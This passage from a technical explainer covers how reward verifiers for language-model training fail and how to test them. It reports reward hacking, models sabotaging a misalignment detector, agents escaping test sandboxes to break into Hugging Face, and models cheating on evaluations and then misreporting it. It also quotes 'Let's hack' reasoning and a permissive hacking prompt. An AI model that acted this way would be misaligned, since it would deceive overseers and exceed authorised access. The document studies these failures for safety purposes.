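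Helff and colleagues' solution is isomorphic verification, which scores the same answer again on a copy of the puzzle with the objects renamed. Train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red. The rule about red cars still works, whereas "train0 goes east" fails because the copy has no train0. An answer that passes on the original and fails on the copy is a shortcut.

GPT-5 took a shortcut on 4 of 1,000 puzzles, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took one on 368. On the hardest 250, GPT-5 nano found a real rule about 3% of the time, and another 184 of its answers passed only on the original puzzle, so about 96% of the answers that the ordinary verifier accepted were shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, from none at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some shortcuts looked like rules, such as one saying that a train goes east if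 it has any of several named cars.

Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, since the other models they tested took none. But two of the three Olmo models they tested also took none despite having such training, and the training methods of the OpenAI models are presumed. However, the third Olmo model took 13 shortcuts after a longer run of the same training as one of the other two.

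Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A rule that merely listed every eastbound train by the colours and lengths of its cars would also pass on the renamed copy. Testing the rule on new trains would be more likely to expose it. The method also needs a change that leaves the task logically the same, which many tasks don't have. For the date-range task, an engineer can move every date in the inputs and expected answers forward by 40 days. A working function still passes, but one that stores the twelve original answers fails.

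### A second measure of success

If no one has labelled any outputs, a more thorough test can provide the comparison. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) did this for MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, by using MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each task from the untrained model and flagged those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with more flagged solutions tended to have more rewarded false positives during training. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.80, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

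But the more thorough test can be wrong as well. In the main set of runs, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests. Zhang's audit confirmed that only about 48% of them were really wrong. Engineers therefore need to read some of the programs on which the tests disagree before deciding which test to trust.

### What the error rates mean for training

The same verifier can give mostly deserved or mostly undeserved rewards, depending on how often the policy succeeds. If p is the share of tasks that the policy truly solves, and FP and FN are the two error rates, then:

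share rewarded = p × (1 − FN) + (1 − p) × FP

Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of right ones. If the policy solves 10% of tasks, 8% of its outputs are right and rewarded, and 4.5% are wrong and rewarded. In total 12.5% earn a reward, and 36% of those rewards are undeserved. The share changes quickly as the policy improves:

| Tasks truly solved | Outputs rewarded | Rewards that are undeserved | Zeros given to right outputs |
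|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 86% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 36% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 6% | 17% |
| 90% | 72.5% | 0.7% | 65% |

False positives therefore matter most on hard tasks and early in training, and false negatives once the policy is good. Even the 90% thresholds in *Aletheia* are loose for hard problems. If both error rates were 10% and the policy solved one problem in ten, half of the rewards would go to wrong solutions.

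Training can still work when a high share of rewards is undeserved. In every row of the table, a right output has an 80% chance of a reward and a wrong one has a 5% chance, so the average update still favours right outputs. But this argument depends on the errors being random. Zhang points out that the errors in real test suites are persistent, because a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests passes it every time.

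### Correcting for a noisy verifier

If the developer knows the error rates, the training algorithm can compensate for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues derive two corrections. The backward correction replaces the verdict, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with an estimate of the true reward:

corrected reward = (verdict − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

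If a checker passes 5% of wrong outputs and fails 20% of right ones, the corrected reward is 0.95 / 0.75, or about 1.27, for a pass and −0.05 / 0.75, or about −0.07, for a fail. This reward averages exactly 1 for right outputs and exactly 0 for wrong ones.

This correction has no effect in standard GRPO, because the advantages depend only on the rewards' relative positions within the group. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed scale instead of the group's standard deviation.

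Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FN). It gives each pass a weight of FN, here 0.2, and each fail a weight of FN − 1, here −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right output and 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.75 for a wrong one. Training then makes wrong outputs less likely, and the probability they lose moves to right ones. To estimate FN during training, the algorithm sends a random sample of rejected outputs to a small verifier model and counts how many it accepts.

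With a real rule-based checker, the forward correction raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% to 43.1%. Rewarding the answers that the small verifier accepted, without the correction, gave an average of 39.3%.

Both corrections assume that every wrong output has the same chance of passing and that every right output has the same chance of failing. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on content, and they tested a case in which the verifier rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training lowered a small model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. However, the simulated false positive rate was 20% for every format, so the policy could not discover a kind of wrong answer that passed more often than the rest.

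Real verifiers often have such a weakness. Suppose a judge model accepts any answer that begins with a certain phrase, and the policy occasionally begins a wrong answer with it. The measured false positive rate stays near 5%, so each of these wrong answers earns 1.27. Right answers average only 1 because the judge rejects some of them, so training favours using the phrase over solving the problem.

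Measuring the error rates again doesn't help, because the correction depends only on the verdict and so gives the same reward to a right answer that passed and an exploit that passed. Once half of the wrong answers use the phrase, the false positive rate is about 52.5% and each pass receives a reward of 1.73, though right answers still average 1. If the false positive rate reaches 80%, the formula divides by zero.

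### Audits of coding tests

Measuring the errors of real test suites takes a lot of work because somebody has to read the tests. Three software engineers reviewed each of the 500 repository tasks in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of these tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them.

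In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. One task was to show type hints in the diagrams that a Python tool draws. Its tests import a function named get_annotation, which isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

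These figures don't give the error rate of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and flawed tests are one reason for failing. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. The 59.4% is the share of chosen tasks with flaws, which differs from the false negative rate, the share of correct solutions that the tests reject. A narrow test still accepts a correct solution that happens to use the expected name.

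When a test requires a name that the task description does not give, a model that remembers the original fix is more likely to use that name. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and connected it with a later version of the software. If developers used such a test as a reward, it would reinforce remembering a fix over working one out.

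OpenAI recommended that developers instead report results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. It later audited that benchmark too and, according to NeuronFeed, estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict. Tests can also be too lenient. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan in which between 25% and 28.5% of the tasks examined in two public collections accepted at least one wrong solution.

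Six engineers can't review each of the 807,693 tasks in SWE-Universe. The Qwen team therefore built a task-quality judge, which *The Verification Horizon* describes. It is an agent that can read the repository, run commands and inspect the tests. It decides whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests match them. The team ran the agent several times on each task, took a majority vote, and compared the results with human annotations:

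| Version of the judge | Clear instructions: precision / recall | Tests match instructions: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, three votes | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| With worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| With worked examples and the original fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Precision here is presumably the share of tasks approved by the judge that the annotators also approved, and recall the share of tasks approved by the annotators that the judge also approved. If so, even the last version, which had the best balance of the two on matching tests, was wrong about nearly a quarter of the tests it approved. The percentages are consistent with a small sample in which the judge approved 41 of 47 good tasks and 13 bad ones. Unclear instructions were easier to detect because the judge didn't have to work out what the tests cover.

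The Qwen team also found that low-quality tasks were much more common among tasks a model never solved. A developer who keeps the hardest tasks to challenge the policy may therefore be collecting broken ones.

### Ranking models and ranking outputs

For rewards that have no right answer to check, developers compare scores with human preferences. The Qwen team did this for the static rubric judge that scores web pages from their code and screenshots. Eight models built pages for 671 tasks, and the team compared the judge's scores with human judgments in two ways:

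| Judge model and prompt | Spearman correlation across eight models | Agreement on individual comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, default | 0.810 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, strict | 0.810 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, default | 0.905 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, strict | 0.905 | 36.1% |

Each Spearman correlation compares the judge's ranking of the eight models with people's ranking, and both rankings combine results from many tasks. The agreement rate is the share of 15,698 "battles", or comparisons between two models' work, in which the judge and people reached the same verdict. In the first row, they agreed in 6,339 battles.

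Agreement rates of 34% to 41% suggest that ties counted as a third verdict, since random choice would agree about half the time with two possible verdicts and about 33% of the time with three. A judge that adds up about 26 checklist items may rarely give two pages the same score, so it would disagree with people on almost every pair they called a tie. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from counting ties this way and not from bad judgment, but the rates still give little reason to trust a single verdict.

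A judge whose individual verdicts are often wrong can still rank models well, because many of its errors cancel out. Suppose it prefers the better model's page only 55% of the time, and its errors are independent. Over 671 tasks, the better model would have a more than 99% chance of winning most comparisons.

Training uses individual scores without first averaging them over the 671 tasks, because GRPO compares pages built for the same prompt. Random errors in these scores slow learning but partly cancel over many updates, while consistent errors don't cancel. Pages from the same policy are also likely to be more alike than pages from different models, which makes them harder to rank.

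A judge can rank models correctly despite a consistent error. If stronger models tend to write longer code, a judge that gives longer code higher scores will rank the models correctly. When those scores are used as the reward, the policy can increase its reward just by writing longer code, as the Qwen team's policy did with static judges.

The table shows that the ranking can be a misleading guide for choosing a reward. Qwen3.6-Max matched people's ranking of the models more closely than Qwen3.7-Plus did, but it agreed with people on fewer individual comparisons. Its advantage in the ranking was also only one pair of models. The team's Kendall correlations, which count pairs of models in the same order, imply that it ordered 25 of the 28 pairs as people did, compared with 24 for Qwen3.7-Plus. The two judges agreed with each other on at least 27 pairs, so they probably share some errors, and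 using one to check the other would miss them.

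## Testing the reward by training a model against it

All the tests so far apply the reward to existing outputs. Each training update moves the policy towards outputs that the reward scores highly, even if they are unlike the ones tested.

Suppose one date-range function in a thousand contains a trick that fools the tests. An engineer who reads 50 functions has a 95% chance of not seeing the trick. If each update raises the odds of the trick by 10%, it will appear in about 93% of functions after 100 updates. The reward's accuracy on the original 50 functions will not have changed.

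To get evidence of behavioural validity, a developer therefore has to train a model on the reward in a trial run and measure the result with something other than that reward.

### Setting up a trial run

For the date-range reward, which consists of twelve unit tests, a trial run could go as follows.

1. The developer chooses an independent measure of success and keeps it out of the reward. Here it could be 200 hidden tests.
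2. The developer sets aside some programming tasks and never trains on them, because a policy can do well on its training tasks by memorising solutions.
3. Before training starts, the developer writes down a stopping rule. For example, the run ends if the independent measure stays three points below its best value for three checkpoints in a row.
4. The developer trains the model with several random seeds, for at least as many updates as the real run will use.
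5. At each checkpoint, the developer plots the reward and the independent measure on the same graph.
6. An engineer reads rollouts that earned a high reward but failed the hidden tests.

The results might look like this:

| Updates | Reward on training tasks | Hidden tests on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 24% |
| 200 | 58% | 52% |
| 400 | 79% | 63% |
| 600 | 92% | 55% |

A developer who saw only the reward would keep the model from update 600, although the model from update 400 is better. The warning sign is that the hidden-test score falls while the reward rises. The gap between the columns at update 400 isn't alarming in itself, since models usually do better on tasks they have trained on.

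Small drops in the pass rate can be due to chance. With 500 held-out tasks, a pass rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is why the stopping rule requires three low checkpoints. Picking the checkpoint with the best score also favours scores that are high by chance, so the final pass rate should be measured on a separate set of tasks.

Several seeds are necessary because training runs vary. If two rewards are equally good, a given one still has a 1 in 8 chance of winning three out of three paired runs, and a 1 in 32 chance of winning five out of five. The length of the trial matters too. One of the mixtures that Sun and Kazakov tried for database questions improved the policy for 250 steps, then destroyed its accuracy by step 300, so a 250-step trial would have missed the failure.

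The independent measure must not share the reward's weaknesses. If both come from judges that prefer long answers, both scores rise as the answers get longer.

Some warning signs don't require a second measure. When a small model that Ackermann and colleagues trained on GSM8K began to exploit its judge, the norm of the policy gradient rose and the true score collapsed. Training software can easily record this norm at every step, and a sudden rise is a reason to inspect the rollouts.

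The policy's written reasoning can also reveal a problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints reasoning from OpenAI models in training. In one excerpt, "Let's hack" follows a plan to report success immediately if the input is empty.

### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how far a developer can optimise a reward before true quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

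One way they optimised was best-of-n sampling, with the proxy choosing among n outputs. They measured the distance from the starting model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the probabilities of outputs change. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

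The starting model scores 0. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly exploitation of the proxy cancels the improvement. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve gives:

| Outputs sampled | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β, which is 2.5 here, or about 1,400 samples. With more samples, the selected outputs have higher proxy scores but lower gold scores. The decline is slow because d grows slowly with n. The gold score would return to 0 at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples.

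Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with 60,000, so the longer experiment was a real prediction. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different curve fitted better:

gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

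Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Runs with and without the penalty had about the same gold score at any given divergence from that model, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings. Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent training recipes omit the penalty when the reward is rule-based.

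Random error in the proxy can't easily explain a falling gold score. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An output that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then expected to be 1 point above average in true quality. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore still improves quality, but by half as much as the proxy score rises. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently, for example by growing larger among the outputs that optimisation favours.

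The experiment is also limited because it defines true quality as the gold model's score. The curves therefore don't show what happens when the people who supply the labels have preferences that a model can exploit.

### What later work changed

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

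Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence the policy may use, the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities limits the improvement. Moving the policy further doesn't help once the information in the labels is used up, and more labels don't help if the policy has to stay close to its starting point. Because of the logarithm and the square root, returns from extra labels diminish rapidly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by only about 22%.

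The rule can also guide how far to optimise. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget of about ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the budget would be 6.9, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 2,700 outputs. In practice nobody knows p, so the formula can show how the budget should grow with the number of comparisons but can't give its exact value.

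The theory assumes that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, which is hardly true of real responses. Still, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experimental results. In these experiments, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

### Correlated proxies

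In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking partly by the effect of training. They start from a base policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

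One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes, but a policy could also raise the average speed by keeping slow cars from joining the road, which would lengthen those cars' commutes. This rarely happens in ordinary driving, so it hardly affects the correlation.

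The definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It is less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which almost any imperfect proxy is hackable if the set of policies is broad enough. It also leaves out cases most practitioners would call hacking. For example, a coding agent that edits its tests on a tenth of tasks may improve enough on the rest that its true reward still exceeds the base policy's.

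A penalty on divergence from the base policy limits how far the correlation can break down. Language-model training usually compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which punishes rare behaviour more heavily as it becomes common. For probabilities p under the new policy and q under the base policy, it is:

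χ² = Σ (p − q)² / q

Suppose the base policy does something in 0.1% of cases. Raising this to 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.37 and a chi-squared divergence of 9.8. Doubling the rate to 20% gives 0.88 and 39.6, so the chi-squared penalty grows fourfold while the KL penalty grows by a factor of about 2.4.

Penalising drift in the situations a model reaches as well as in its actions gave a higher true reward than penalising drift in actions alone, both in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control and in training a language model on preferences. However, the algorithm has to train a second network to estimate the drift and, like other drift penalties, this one limits useful learning.

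### Delay, plateau or collapse

For pass-or-fail rewards, the important question is whether the policy can learn to trigger the verifier's errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding errors to a perfect verifier and training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. Both models start at about 20% on this task and reach about 90% with correct rewards. Each run had 500 steps, with four rollouts for each of 64 problems.

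| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers, or rejects 50% of right ones, at random | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any output that contains "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any output that contains "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

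When the verifier rejected right answers, the models learned to avoid the rejections, and their accuracy then recovered and improved as usual. But they avoided the rejections in undesirable ways. Qwen began to answer in Chinese to get around the rule against English, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

A verifier that accepted approximate answers did lasting damage to training. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned a reward, so groups no longer contained differences in reward for the model to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising.

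The difference between "Certainly" and "python" came from what the models wrote after each word. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly reasoned correctly afterwards, while those that learned to write "python" produced code and then invented its output, because they could not run it.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a conditional advantage, the average advantage under correct rewards of outputs that contain a pattern. For example, in a group with four right and four wrong answers, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that occurs in three right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.5, while a phrase in one right answer and three wrong ones has −0.5. Common phrases with negative values led to collapse when the verifier rewarded them, and common phrases with positive values usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with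 negative values tended to disappear before they caused harm.

The verifier's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the right number gave fewer false positives at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training against it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors probably push the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

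Using the correct verifier at some training steps helped. Using it at one step in ten mostly restored normal learning in runs that would otherwise have reached a plateau, but runs that would have collapsed needed it at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept triggering the error and learned to combine the trigger with correct work. This suggests that a developer with an expensive but reliable check, such as expert review, can get much of its benefit by applying it to a small share of training. A small share may not be enough if the flawed verifier rewards behaviour that conflicts with the task.

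### Training on leaky tests

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors to be easy to exploit, whereas Zhang studied the errors that occur naturally in MBPP's tests. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison and the standard for judging it before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks under two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used the extra tests from MBPP+. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each reward, using the same seeds and settings, and then used the extra tests to score all the models on held-out tasks. Zhang had decided in advance to count a loss of less than 1.5 points as harmless.

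The models trained on the original tests scored 0.20 points lower, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval was 0.75 points, but their reward during training was 8.37 points higher. The leaky original tests therefore inflated the reward without measurably affecting what the model learned. Programs that failed the extra tests received 45.9% of the rewards on tasks that an audit had flagged before training, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

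The 1.5-point margin is generous, because training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks. Even a loss of half the margin, 0.75 points, would be at least a quarter of that gain. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment could not reliably detect losses between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

The policy showed little sign of learning to exploit the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. Runs of 800 steps on two other small models also showed no growth in false positives, though only one of these comparisons was sensitive enough to be convincing.

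These errors did much less harm than the word "python", probably mainly because no single trick worked across tasks. A wrong program that passes three tests for one task is useless for the next, whereas "python" earned a reward on every problem. A coding agent that can edit its test files is closer to the "python" case, because the same trick works in many repositories. Zhang's models also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find general tricks that these did not.

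Developers could most easily improve the reward by fixing the worst tests. Fixing those for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives, making the training reward more informative even if the model hardly changed.

### What else a model learns from hacking

A trial run can also reveal effects on tasks that the reward never scored. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what happens after a model learns to cheat in coding environments that the company uses to train its own models. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to manipulate the reward, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Once successful hacks appeared in more than 2% of attempts, misaligned behaviour increased on all six of the study's evaluations.

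The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to follow safety rules. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned on programming tasks.

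The study shows what can happen once a model uses the hacks regularly. It doesn't measure how often a model would discover them unaided, because the researchers supplied them.

The team also tried changing the training prompt instead of the reward, a method called inoculation prompting. The prompt states that hacking is acceptable in the current task. The wider misalignment fell greatly when prompts encouraged hacking and rose when they strictly forbade it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already uses the technique.

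The likely explanation is that the prompt changes what the model learns from a successful hack. Training reinforces breaking the rules if the instructions forbid hacking and hacking is still rewarded, but not if the instructions permit it, because the model is then following them. The blog Astral Codex Ten points to a similar 2025 result by Owain Evans and colleagues. A model they trained to write insecure code became malicious in general, but not when the user wanted the code for a class on security.

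Researchers have since compared prompts that range from permissive to strict. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five. The most permissive includes the instruction "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explains that this will help researchers test their environments. The next makes passing the grading script the only goal. A neutral version just describes the hacks, a stricter one calls them undesirable, and the strictest adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them.

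Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the policy from learning to exploit the reward, and time spent on exploits slows its learning of the task. The developer also has to rely on the model behaving differently when the prompt doesn't permit hacking.

Teaching the model in advance that hacking is acceptable seems to work less well than saying so in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good values, then trained it with 24 steps of reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent misalignment from spreading, though this result may not hold for longer runs.

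### A model trained on flawed environments

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported a larger test of the same problem. They collected the worst training environments they could find, many of them badly built or impossible to solve honestly, and trained a version of Claude on them. They called the model Hacker-Opus.

Hacker-Opus cheated on benchmarks in many ways. When the researchers recreated the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July, it hacked there too. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, a forum post about the study, reports that the model never made unauthorised attacks before this training. The comparison makes reward hacking a plausible cause of such attacks, though it doesn't establish what caused the behaviour of other developers' models.

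On ordinary requests, Hacker-Opus did no worse than the standard model. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it it would be graded and making the grader visible. The bad behaviour had spread from some graded tasks to others, but to harmful requests only when they looked like graded tasks.

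This is narrower than the misalignment in the 2025 study, but after training on human feedback, that study's model also behaved well in conversation and badly on programming tasks. In both cases, a developer who tested only ordinary conversations would have missed the problem.

The form of the reward may affect which behaviours spread from training to use. Astral Codex Ten reports a suggestion from John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the overoptimisation study. As the blog understands it, a model can hack an automatic grader but can only flatter or mislead a grader that applies a rubric. Human users are more like the rubric grader, so a model that treats them like a grader would mislead them in subtler ways. This is still a conjecture, because no experiment has separated the effects of the two forms of reward.

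### Measuring hacking in finished models

Real incidents suggest that pre-release tests had been missing this behaviour. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* reports that OpenAI found the models were looking for answers to the problem they had been set. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. On either account, the attack was aimed at the evaluation more than at Hugging Face itself. But because it took place during a test, it doesn't show which training reward led to it.

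Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. In its later assessment, Anthropic said that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment of this severity. It has since added a hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules.

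Impossible tasks are useful because a model can succeed only by cheating. The coding problems in *Shallow Beliefs* have tests that require wrong answers, so a correct program fails, and a program passes only if it stores the expected answers or exits before the tests run. A developer can therefore count hacks without judging the model's intentions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating, with 475 runs for each. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training matters more than capability. When asked afterwards, the models both identified what they had done and called it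 wrong less than half the time, so asking a model whether it cheated is a weak check.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published hacking rates for a wider range of models, based on 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these figures:

| Model | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
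| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's comparison. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. This makes the comparison more independent than a developer's own tests.

The gap between 4% and 60% is too large to dismiss, but the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% could depend on a few scenarios. Rankings can also change with the test and the model version. In AISI's tests that summer, older OpenAI models had cheated more than Anthropic's. Many rewards and other kinds of training shape a finished model, so its developer can't tell from a high rate which reward to fix. To find out, the developer needs trial runs that change one reward at a time.

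In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. For a reward, the evidence could include trial runs with several seeds, the point at which independent scores began to fall, and hacking rates on impossible tasks. Extrapolating from a small trial to a full run would be the hardest part to defend, since a larger model may find exploits that a smaller one did not. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the measurements at checkpoints during the full run and continuing only if the results stay within preset limits.

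## What can be proved about a reward

Unlike a trial run, a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the conclusion.

### Progress bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent that earns reward only for finishing a long task may try many times before it earns any. Developers therefore tend to add bonuses for progress, but the agent can often collect these without finishing the task. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist got a bonus for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus again on every lap.

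A coding agent can do the same. Suppose three tests of the date-range function fail, and the agent earns 10 for repairing them all plus 1 each time a failing test starts to pass. An agent that repairs all three earns 13. An agent that repeatedly repairs and breaks one test earns 1 per repair, so after 14 repairs it has earned more without finishing the job.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds this term to the reward for each step:

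F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and a value of 1 means no discounting. If the potential is minus the number of failing tests and γ = 1, repairing one of three failing tests earns −2 − (−3) = 1, breaking it again earns −1, and the cycle earns 0 in total.

The method works because each potential appears twice along a path, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

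total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

All attempts at a task start from the same state, so the second term is the same for every policy. If the first term is zero, shaping adds the same constant to every attempt and can't change which policy is best. With γ = 0.9, the date-range example gives:

| Behaviour | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Repair all three tests and stop | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3 |
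| Repair and break one test forever | 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, −0.7, … | 3 |
| Do nothing forever | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, … | 3 |

In an endless run, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a run that ends, the potential must be zero in the final state. This condition is easy to break because rollouts often stop at a step limit. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the shaped total then depends on the last state the agent reached, which depends on the policy.

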